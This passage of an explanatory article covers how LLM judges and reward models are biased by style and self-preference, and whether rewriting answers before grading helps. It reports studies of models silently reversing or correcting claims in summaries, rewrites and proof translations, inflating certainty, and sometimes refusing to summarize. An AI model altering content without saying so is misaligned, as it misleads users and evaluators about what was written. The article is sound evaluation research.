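| Kimi-K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

The gains were small. Three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The swap also made some judges less likely to choose their own answer when it was right. Across all pairs with exactly one right answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, including DeepSeek-V3, which dropped 2.8 points.

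Swapping in synonyms does not seem to have made the answers worse. Mahbub and Feng hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the swap, with five people judging each, and found no difference in quality. They also gave the altered answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair, and those judges' verdicts changed much less than the verdicts of judges that had written one of them.

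A fuller rewrite had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer in the judge's own style, expecting this to remove the remaining cues. Instead, the judges recognized their own answers more often and voted for their own wrong answers more often. Their explanation is that once both answers sound alike, a judge picks the one it agrees with.

If that is correct, no rewriting prompt can correct a judge model's factual errors. A judge that has wrongly learned that thorough reheating makes old rice safe will rate $N(B)$ above $N(A)$, however plainly both are worded.

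The paraphrase result has another possible explanation. The judge that reworded the right answer had got the question wrong, so it may have weakened the case for that answer. The human quality check covered only the synonym swap. In rewrite-then-grade, a separate model would rewrite both answers, and Mahbub and Feng note that they did not test changes to both.

Style still affected at least the three stronger judges. They became more likely to select the rival's correct choice when it came with each judge's own explanation. The two weaker judges tended to prefer whichever choice came with the rival's reasoning.

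Checking that a rewrite preserves meaning is easier for computer code, because programs can be tested. Mahbub and Feng had a separate model restyle Python programs and discarded the 2 percent whose output no longer matched the original. Two Llama judges compared their own faulty programs with correct ones from six other models. After the restyling, the judges picked the correct program more often in 8 of the 12 pairings and equally often in the other 4. The samples seem to have been small, since the biggest gain, from 22.7 to 54.5 percent, fits a change from 5 to 12 correct verdicts out of 22.

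### Was it self-preference at all?

A judge that answers a question wrongly probably finds it hard, and may then misjudge anyone's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook much of this confusion for self-preference. Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer to the same question from another model. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for a wrong answer over a better one, self-preference is the difference

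$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

A judge that is merely confused should vote for each wrong answer about equally often, so $\Delta$ should be near zero. Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, it accounted for 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference.

One of the four was the authorship study, for which they retested three of the five main judges on the reading questions. Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 30.0 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B with 33.5 percent. But both were more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 and 7.6 percentage points, so neither was favoring itself. Llama-4-Scout did favor itself, but by only 6.5 points of the apparent 35.3.

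This fits Mahbub and Feng's observation that harmful self-preference is a problem in the larger models. Roytburg and colleagues did not retest the two largest, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, so the original finding may be more reliable for them.

They also report no result for the synonym swap, so they give no reason to doubt that it changed the judges' votes. Why it did so is less clear. If a judge is unsure, changing two words may be enough to alter its vote, whoever wrote the answer. The comparison with outside judges does not rule this out, because an outside judge may have known the right answer and had little reason to change its vote. A better control would swap two words in other models' wrong answers to questions that the judge had also got wrong. If the votes changed just as much, self-recognition would explain little of the effect.

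### Rewriting both answers

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the full procedure by rewriting every answer with the same model. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from users with known interests. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover the points the user cared about and one to avoid them. Human raters considered both answers good in general, but on the user's own criteria they gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5. The answers in a pair therefore differ mainly in substance, so a good rewrite should not change the verdicts.

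Qwen2.5-32B reworded all the answers, varying vocabulary and sentence structure while keeping the meaning. Six reward models scored both versions. Each model's accuracy changed only slightly, by between −2.1 and +0.8 percentage points.

This suggests that a full paraphrase can preserve the content a reward model responds to. It is not evidence that paraphrasing removes a bias, because there was little stylistic bias to remove. Simple classifiers given only features such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer just 61 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

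The averages could also have stayed stable because many reversed verdicts cancelled each other out. It is also unclear why Skywork-V2-8B starts this test at 62.0 percent accuracy when its results across the same three subject areas average 68.5 percent elsewhere in the paper.

### Flattery and self-promotion

None of these experiments set out to remove praise or self-promotion. No one seems to have published a direct test of rewrite-then-grade against either.

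The closest method to rewriting answers before grading is the scoring in *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy in longer conversations. Its judge model identifies the strongest sentence that gives users the credit, blame, praise or concealment they hoped for, then assesses what would change if that sentence were removed. The reply scores 2 if the recommendation would stay the same, 3 if the user would come away with a different message, and 4, the worst score, if the favored claim is the whole point of the reply or comes back after a challenge.

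For emotional support, the judge is supposed to ignore the warm words and consider whether the rest of the reply responds to the person who wrote, which separates attention to the user from friendly phrasing. A reply that would read the same for any user scores poorly. But the warm words aren't deleted, so the judge still reads them, including any compliments, and they may influence the score.

Researchers could test rewriting directly by collecting correct and incorrect answers, adding praise or self-promotion to a copy of each, and having a scorer grade every version before and after rewriting. Rewriting would have worked if the additions raised scores before rewriting but not after, and if correct answers still scored higher than incorrect ones.

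Rewriting would probably work well on Answer B's opening compliment and its claim to be complete, because a rewriting model can delete both without changing the advice. It could not remove agreement with a user who already believed the rice was safe, because the answer expresses that agreement with the word "Yes", which $N$ has to keep.

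## What else does a rewrite change?

The rewriting model is supposed to keep the "Yes" in Answer B, but it might not. Even if its prompt asks only for the removal of praise, headings and self-promotion, it could return this:

> No. Reheating the rice until it is steaming hot kills the bacteria but does not destroy the toxins they left behind, so the rice is not safe to eat.

This version is plain, well written and true, but it gives the opposite of Answer B's advice. In the earlier example, the judge model scored the rewrites of Answers A and B at 8 and 3 out of 10. It might give this version a 9 for explaining what reheating does and doesn't do, and Answer B would then beat Answer A.

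### Correcting mistakes without saying so

Training language models not to spread false or harmful claims seems to make them worse at reporting such claims accurately. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues measured this effect in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) with 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair follow the same template, but one makes a claim that fits what the models have learned and the other makes the opposite claim. A faithful summary of either document reports its claim as written.

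Every model summarized the conflicting documents less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and summarized only 66.7 percent of them faithfully. The gap almost disappeared on contested political and historical questions, which suggests that the models mainly alter claims that contradict something they have firmly learned. They are therefore likely to alter food safety advice.

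The models failed in different ways. On safety and social topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually failed by declining to write a summary, which an evaluator would notice. One version of the open model Tulu-3 70B reversed the claim without warning in 46.9 percent of cases, up from 6.2 percent before it was trained on preferred and rejected answers. Gemma-3 27B often kept the claim and added a separate disclaimer. Zahraei and colleagues count that as faithful, but in rewrite-then-grade the disclaimer would reveal to the scorer that the answer is wrong.

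A summary gives a model more freedom than a sentence-by-sentence rewrite, so these rates may be too high for grading. But models also change content in tasks that allow almost no freedom. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes a student who wrote that 3 + 2 = 6. GPT-4.1 mini transcribed the page three times and corrected the sum on the third run. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user asked ChatGPT-6 to translate a wrong proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. ChatGPT-6 returned a correct proof, which hid the user's mistake.

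Explicitly telling a model not to correct anything helps somewhat. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested such an instruction on two models that transcribe images of text containing scrambled or misspelled words. With the instruction, those words caused roughly 30 to 50 percent fewer extra errors, but the models were slightly less accurate on ordinary text. The test covered spelling mistakes, and a false claim about food may be harder for a model to leave uncorrected.

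### Making answers sound surer

A rewrite can keep every claim and still change how certain each one sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a radiology report listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

In one study, five models paraphrased single sentences stating scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5 to 64 percent of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two did both about equally often. Human-written news reports on the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in 23.9 percent of cases, although journalists had more reason to change the wording.

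Belem and colleagues then added instructions to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty. The average rate across models fell only from 50.6 to 40.1 percent, but the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common. That helps when an evaluator ranks models by averaging grades over thousands of answers, since the errors partly cancel, but it does little to make the grade of any one answer more accurate.

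They also found that the distortion increased when the model always chose the most probable next word, a setting evaluators often use to make results repeatable. Repeated paraphrasing also increased it in medical text, where Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 percent of sentences after one round and 40 percent after five.

The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to hedged answers. A rewriter that deletes hedges would hide that fault, because the hedges would be gone before the answers were scored. It would also prevent careful answers from getting credit for expressing doubt.

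### The rewriter's own habits

Rewriting also replaces the writer's style with the rewriting model's. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, under three prompts. The prompts asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, simply to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

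Van Nuenen measured 13 features, including contractions, commas and first-person pronouns. The table shows the average size of the change, in standard deviations, regardless of direction. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

| Rewriting model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
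| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

The instruction to preserve the voice reduced the change by about a third. It worked better against additions than against losses, reducing the increase in emotional words by about 55 percent but the decline in first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15 percent. The instruction seems to have backfired in one case, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a line that was not in the original story, about something shifting inside the narrator.

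All three models moved the stories toward the same polished style. When van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its source by style alone, he succeeded for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites and under 2 percent of the other two models' rewrites, compared with 0.3 percent by chance. This convergence is partly what an evaluator wants for grading. But under the basic "improve" prompt, the models also used 14 percent more emotional words and fewer connectives such as "because", so the shared style wasn't neutral, and it harmed the reasoning. A prompt that names a plain target style might do better, but van Nuenen did not test one.

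Light editing can also change a text's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku, prompted to correct only grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and dropped the "perhaps". The models had also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged larger changes than a grammar prompt alone.

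A rewrite can also hide real differences in clarity. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote the replies in which AI agents report their work to users. The share of unusable replies fell from 72 to 47 percent for Claude Opus 5 and from 25 to 13 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap between them shrank from 47 to 34 points. Users benefit from the rewrites, but an evaluator who graded them would underestimate how much clearer GPT-5.6 Sol's own replies were. DeepSeek also had a record of each agent's work, so it could add missing information that an ordinary rewriter would not have.

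### When the form is the answer

If a user asks for a poem, a plain prose version is no longer a correct answer. A table is much less useful when a rewriter turns its rows into sentences. If someone asks for help apologizing to a friend, a rewriter instructed to remove sympathy and regret would remove what the user requested.

A rewrite can also replace a clarifying question with an answer, even when the question may be the right reply. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to make chatbot answers more positive and change nothing else. One answer apologized for not understanding and asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". GPT-4o replaced it with an enthusiastic explanation of the company of that name, and a reward model's score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. They found that GPT-4o often answered questions it should have reworded, so they added an instruction against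 it.

### RATE: rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues wanted to measure how much a reward model's score depends on a single feature, such as length or sentiment. When they used GPT-4o to rewrite answers with only that feature changed, it also corrected typos that it had been told to leave alone. The difference in score between an original and its rewrite therefore combines the effect of the feature with the effect of other changes made in rewriting. Evaluators face the same problem if they compare the grades of originals and rewrites to see how much style mattered.

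Their solution is to compare a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Let $w = 1$ mean that an answer $y$ has the feature and $w = 0$ that it doesn't, and let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be the rewritten answer with the feature set to $w$. Leaving the question out of the notation, the estimated effect for one answer is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} S(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - S(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the feature} \\ S(\text{Re}(y,1)) - S(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

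For each answer, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) subtracts the score of a rewrite without the feature from the score of a rewrite with it. It then averages this difference, $\delta$, over all the answers.

The paper's test case uses a feature that should not matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typos only to reviews that did. These are the rewards for two of the reviews:

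| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

When we compare originals with rewrites, the vowel appears to lower the first review's score by 2 points and leave the second's unchanged, for an average effect of −1. RATE gives 0 for the first and −0.1 for the second, an average of −0.05. GPT-4o had fixed the typos in the first rewrite, so they could not affect the comparison between the two rewrites. Across the full set of reviews, as the researchers added more typos, RATE's estimate stayed near zero while the single-rewrite estimate became more negative.

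To see when this works, suppose the score is a sum $f(w) + g(e)$. Here $f$ covers the chosen feature and everything the rewriter leaves alone, and $g$ covers whatever the rewriter changes by accident, such as typos. The accidental features are $e_0$ in the original, $e_1$ in the rewrite and $e_2$ in the second rewrite. For an answer that has the feature, the two methods measure

$$\begin{aligned} \text{original} - \text{rewrite} &= f(1) - f(0) + g(e_0) - g(e_1) \\ \text{RATE} &= f(1) - f(0) + g(e_2) - g(e_1) \end{aligned}$$

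RATE's main assumption is that accidental changes are equally likely in both directions of rewriting, so the last two terms of the second line cancel on average. It also assumes that the effects add, which means that a typo must lower the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the feature.

Neither is guaranteed. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5 mini rated ordinary rewrites 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature but 7.97 when they removed one, so errors may well depend on direction. A more basic difficulty is that a rewrite can also change the facts, as it does in one of Reber and colleagues' own examples. To make an answer more negative, GPT-4o changed a list of what a criminal justice degree could do for students into a list of what it could not. The second rewrite changed it back. The reward was 0.107 for the original, 0.039 for the first rewrite and 0.109 for the second,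 and RATE attributes the whole 0.070 difference between the rewrites to sentiment.

On real reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and a larger effect of sentiment, than a simple comparison of answers with and without each feature. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent bias toward length may come from the data, since longer answers can differ from shorter ones in other ways. They also compared FsfairX with OffsetBias, a reward model designed to correct several of FsfairX's biases. OffsetBias improved less on length than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

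RATE measures a scorer's average response to a feature and cannot fix the grade of an individual answer. But a rewrite's side effects also cancel in rewrite-then-grade when the rewriter changes both answers in the same way. If it removes typos from both, neither gains an advantage. The effect of silently correcting a mistake doesn't cancel, because only the answer that was wrong improves.

### How good are meaning checks?

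A meaning check should catch such a correction. In the simplest kind, another model judges whether two texts have the same meaning. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used one in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased 400 responses with as few of the original words as possible. GPT-5 mini compared all 400 paraphrases with the originals and flagged 9, or 2.25 percent. The researchers also read a random 40 and accepted 39. The one they rejected was for a prompt with a unique correct answer, such as the name of a country, where different wording made the answer wrong.

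These results are encouraging but not conclusive. With one failure in 40, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 13 percent. GPT-5 mini was told only to check whether the two texts had similar meaning, so a paraphrase that changed "may" to "will" would probably pass. We also don't know how many bad paraphrases it missed.

The paraphrases also made the scorers less accurate. A group of conventional reward models picked the preferred response in 75.2 percent of the original pairs but only 68.7 percent of the paraphrased ones. The flagged paraphrases could explain at most 4.5 of those 6.5 points, even if every one had reversed a verdict, so the unfamiliar wording probably mattered too. The drop was larger than any in *Personalized RewardBench*, perhaps because GPT-4.1 had to avoid the original words. A rewriting prompt should therefore ask for plain wording rather than maximum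 difference.

Another common check uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and measures how close two texts' lists are. Van Nuenen's rewrites had an average similarity to their sources of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs, and van Nuenen took this as confirmation that the content had survived. Abdulhai and colleagues used what appears to be the same embedding model and interpreted the shifts they found as changes in meaning. Embeddings reflect wording as well as content, so they cannot establish whether a rewrite preserved the meaning. They may also barely change when adding or removing a "not" reverses a sentence's meaning.

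More specific checks should work better. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) rewrite mathematical proofs as short, self-contained steps before looking for errors. A model can then compare the rewrite with the original, list and repair any discrepancies, and repeat until it finds none. To compare certainty, Belem and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 mini the original and the rewrite without saying which was which, asked which sounded more certain, and then swapped the order. Its judgments correlated at 0.47 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. People agreed only weakly with each other about certainty, so this kind of check is most reliable for large changes.

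### Small averages, large errors

A low average error rate can hide serious errors if they cluster in the answers that matter most. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged 40 of 1,155 translations unfaithful (3.5 percent), but the rate was 2 percent for correct steps and 19 percent for incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the system fixed a small mistake because Lean would otherwise have rejected the step, even though it was prompted to preserve the student's meaning. An English rewrite doesn't have to pass Lean's checks, so it may have fewer such errors.

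Suppose a rewriter corrects one in five wrong answers and leaves correct answers alone. A model that is wrong 20 percent of the time would appear wrong 16 percent of the time, and one that is wrong 5 percent of the time would appear wrong 4 percent. The rewriter would correct at most 4 percent of either model's answers, but it would cut the gap between their error rates from 15 percentage points to 12.

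A rewrite can also change exact answers and expressions of doubt, and an overall pass rate can hide these errors. Few long chat responses depend on one name or number, so a rewriter that often garbles names could still pass 98 percent of the time on a collection of them. The same rewriter might fail constantly on a set of factual questions. Hedges may also be rare overall but common in medical answers, where a rewriter that drops them could fail much more often.

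### Controls to run

Most of these problems are measurable before any grading starts. A careful user would do the following:

- Put known mistakes into correct answers, rewrite them and count how many the rewriter repairs. Do the same with hedges, names and numbers, and report each rate separately.
- Rewrite some plain answers that contain nothing to remove. If their scores change, the cause is the rewriting itself.
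- Set aside answers whose form the user requested, and grade the originals.
- Always start from the original answer, since repeated rewriting can add to the distortion. RATE's second rewrite is only for measuring a scorer.
- Use a different model for the meaning check, and ask it separately about the conclusion, the names and numbers, the degree of certainty, and any claims that are missing or new.
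- Repeat the grading with a second rewriting model. If the ranking changes, it depends partly on the rewriter.
- Look up any fault or strength that decides a close comparison in the original answer before counting it.
- Have a person grade the originals of any answers that repeatedly fail the meaning check. Dropping them would remove wrong answers more often than correct ones and make careless models look better.

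## Can a judge be told to ignore style, or be shown only the claims?

Every rewrite gives a model a chance to change an answer's advice. An evaluator can avoid that risk by leaving the answers alone and changing the judge model's prompt. For the rice question, the added instruction might read:

> Compliments to the user, headings, length and statements about an answer's own quality are not evidence that its advice is right or wrong. Do not reward or penalize them.

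The word "penalize" matters because all five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked down padded answers. If the judge follows the instruction, Answer B loses whatever credit it got for its headings and opening compliment. But the instruction, like a rewrite, cannot correct a judge's mistaken beliefs about food safety.

### Five judges and nine ways to run them

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain baseline prompt, using five models from 2024 and 2025. To measure the effect of formatting, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 50 questions in both plain prose and markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bullets and bold type. The content was the same, so an unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. Soumik showed each pair in both orders and subtracted the share of verdicts for prose from the share for markdown.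 A result of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose markdown.

The length scores in the table work the same way. They come from 50 pairs in which one answer had extra wording but no new facts.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Chose markdown in 30 pairs that people also judged (%) | Preference for length | Preference for length after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
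| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 90 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 83 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 73 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 53 | −0.04 | 0.26 |

Two people, Soumik and a volunteer, chose markdown 57 percent of the time in those 30 pairs. Soumik concludes that four of the judges are biased and are not just recognizing that markdown is easier to read. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the two people agreed on only 53 percent of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Even the top of that margin, 70 percent, is far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97 percent. The evidence of bias is much weaker for Llama, which chose markdown 73 percent of the time.

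The preference also depended on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time, but on creative writing their scores were 0.25 and 0. Headings and lists probably help more in a worked solution than in a story, so part of the preference may be justified.

Soumik's main comparison covers four remedies. In a position swap, the judge compares the answers twice, in opposite orders, and the result is a tie if the verdicts disagree. With a rubric, the judge also scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, it analyzes the answers before giving a verdict. The combined method uses the rubric and the reasoning together, in both orders. (The other four were two kinds of majority vote, a reference answer and a larger combination.)

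Reasoning reduced the preference for markdown the most, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but it made four of the five judges favor longer answers more. The combined method lowered Llama's preference for markdown slightly, to 0.35, and raised Claude's to 0.73. The position swap changed the preference for markdown by at most 0.06.

Soumik measured accuracy on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has ordinary questions with human votes, and LLMBar has pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Each cell gives the percentage of correct verdicts on MT-Bench, then on LLMBar.

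| Judge | Baseline | Position swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
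| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |

A judge can become more accurate without becoming less biased. The combined method raised Claude's agreement with the MT-Bench voters by 11.5 points, but Claude's preference for markdown also grew. The voters may have liked formatting too, and if so, a judge that shares their bias would score as more accurate.

Ties explain some of the other differences. People called 24 percent of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while under the baseline prompt every judge except Claude called only 3 or 4 percent ties. A method that produces more ties can therefore raise agreement with people on MT-Bench. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is a mistake, and the combined method cut Llama's accuracy there from 66.5 to 53.5 percent.

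Soumik advises evaluators to normalize formatting or tell judges to disregard it, but none of the nine methods does either.

### Warning the judge, or having it reconsider

In October 2026, Yin, Wu and colleagues tested such an instruction in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. In their first method, the prompt describes a bias and warns the judge against it. For formatting, they tell the judge that good presentation doesn't make a wrong answer right and that it should not penalize plain text. In their second method, which they call self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for signs of the bias, and then decides again.

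They used 500 questions for each of seven biases. To test formatting, they added neat equations, step headings and a boxed result to a wrong mathematical solution, and left the right one in plain text. To test citations, they cited invented research in the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of times each judge chose the right answer.

| Judge | Formatting: standard prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing | Fake citations: standard prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
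|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

The warning about formatting made all three judges slightly less accurate, but the drop was only two to four answers out of 500 and could be chance. Self-debiasing did better than the warning. The pattern for length was similar. Self-debiasing raised Gemma's accuracy from 76.4 to 91.6 percent, while the warning lowered it by a percentage point.

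The warning worked better than self-debiasing against fake citations, correcting 62 of Claude's 106 errors compared with 28. When Claude reviewed its own verdicts, it often identified a citation as fake and the claim as false, but still reported no bias because the wrong answer addressed the question more directly.

The standard prompt already told the judges to be objective and focus on correctness, so the baseline figures reflect some instruction too. A bigger problem is that the right answer was always the plainer one. A judge that always picked the plainer answer would score 100 percent, so the test can't detect overcorrection. Self-debiasing also gives a judge a second chance to check the arithmetic, although this seems to explain little of the gain on length. When Yin and colleagues had Claude look for bias in general, without naming length, its accuracy rose only from 94.0 to 94.8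 percent, compared with 98.6 percent when they named length.

Another warning told the judges to ignore how certain an answer sounds. On questions where the wrong answer sounded more confident, it raised accuracy by almost 4 points for two of the three judges. But it could also make a judge of food safety advice ignore the difference between "may leave toxins" and "always leaves toxins".

### Giving the judge a description of the style

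Ji and colleagues trained their module to describe each text's style to the judge. They ran the judge on each research idea once with a correct description and once with the module's, and adjusted the module until the judge's outputs were similar.

They compared four set-ups, using four general-purpose judges and three amounts of background literature. The first results column shows the average difference between the scores for a styled version of an idea and a neutral paraphrase, so lower is better. The other two columns show percentages of pairs, and higher is better.

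| Help given to the judge | Score change due to style | Stronger idea scored higher | Plain strong idea beat a weak one in persuasive packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 50.4 | 55.4 |
| Prompt to consider style | 0.581 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| Description from a general language model | 0.999 | 56.0 | 85.3 |
| Description from the trained module | 0.501 | 75.9 | 89.9 |

Prompting judges to consider style made little difference on average, but it strongly affected individual judges. When given no background literature, Qwen3.5-27B scored the stronger idea higher 51 percent of the time without the prompt and 76 percent with it, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 76 to 48 percent. The descriptions from a general language model apparently made the judges overcorrect, since their scores changed with style almost twice as much as before.

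The trained module reduced the effect of style by only about 11 percent. It mainly helped the judge recognize stronger ideas, which is odd for a module that describes style. The module may also be passing on information about substance, since part of its task is to determine whether a text differs from a neutral version in style or in content, and the researchers' variants include hollow and flawed ideas as well as verbose ones. That information would still be useful to a judge, but the improvement would not then come from ignoring style.

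A judge that is barely affected by style can still fail to recognize the stronger idea. When OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, was given background literature from the idea's field, style changed its scores by only 0.078 on average, but it never scored the stronger idea higher.

### Checking the claims

A judge that knows nothing about rice toxins needs facts, and claim scoring can supply them by looking up what an answer asserts. Arena launched a ranking based partly on this idea on July 14, 2026. It works in six steps:

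1. Arena takes a random sample of the comparisons on its site.
2. It breaks each answer into single claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web.
3. Search agents look up each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts the estimates using a set of verified examples, so that claims rated at 80 percent should be true about 80 percent of the time.
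4. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer and turns the difference into a result between 0 and 1.
5. If only one answer contains checkable claims, it ties when they are true in aggregate and loses when they are false. If neither answer contains any, only the visitor's vote counts.
6. Arena fits one set of strengths to the votes and the factual results together, giving the factual results a weight of 25 percent.

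If $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ are the two averages, the factual result for Answer A is

$$y_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar p_A - \bar p_B)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how far a given difference moves the result away from a tie. Arena chose it so that the factual results vary as much as the votes do. The strengths $\beta$ then minimize

$$L(\beta) = (1 - w)\,L_{\text{votes}}(\beta) + w\,L_{\text{facts}}(\beta)$$

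plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. Each $L$ is the usual Bradley-Terry measure of how badly the strengths predict the results, and $w$ is 0.25.

Answer A makes two checkable claims, that bacteria can multiply in the rice overnight and that they can leave toxins which reheating does not destroy. Suppose their average probability is 0.96. Answer B claims that reheating kills the bacteria (say 0.90) and that the rice is then safe (0.06), for an average of 0.48. With $\tau$ at 0.2, Answer A gets 0.92 of a win. The compliment and the claim to be "thorough and complete" do not affect this result, because neither is a fact an agent could look up.

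Now suppose Answer B also explained that water keeps the rice from drying out, a cover traps steam and stirring spreads the heat, and that each of these claims scored 0.96. Its average would rise to 0.77, and Answer A would get only 0.72 of a win. The advice would be just as dangerous, but the average gives a fatal error the same weight as any other claim. Padding an answer with true claims can therefore hide a mistake in the average.

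The difference could decide which model ranks higher. Suppose voters choose the effusive model over the terse one 60 percent of the time and every question is like the one about rice. If both parts of the formula are averages per comparison, the effusive model's estimated chance of winning falls to $0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.08$, or 47 percent. With the extra cooking facts, it would be 52 percent, and the effusive model would stay ahead.

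The rule for answers without claims has a similar weakness. If Answer A said only "Throw it away", it would contain no claims to check. It would probably beat the original Answer B, whose claims are slightly more false than true on average, but only tie with the padded version of B.

### What Arena found

By the launch, Arena had checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 comparisons on its text leaderboard and 40,000 on its search leaderboard, where models can use the web. Text answers contained five claims on average and search answers nearly ten. About 87 percent of the claims in text answers were true, as were 89 percent of those in search answers. Models were most accurate in mathematics and least accurate on legal and government questions.

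Popularity and accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply. These comparisons are not entirely fair, because each model makes different claims, and one that gives precise figures is more likely to be wrong than one that keeps to familiar facts.

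Arena also explains why it checks claims when it already has style control. Good formatting and prose help people understand an answer, so rewarding them isn't a mistake in itself. Arena is more concerned that an attractive answer can hide errors, which it would rather look for directly than infer from style. Voters do seem to need that help, since Miroyan (2026), in *Search Arena*, found that the number of citations influenced votes even when the cited content did not directly support the claims.

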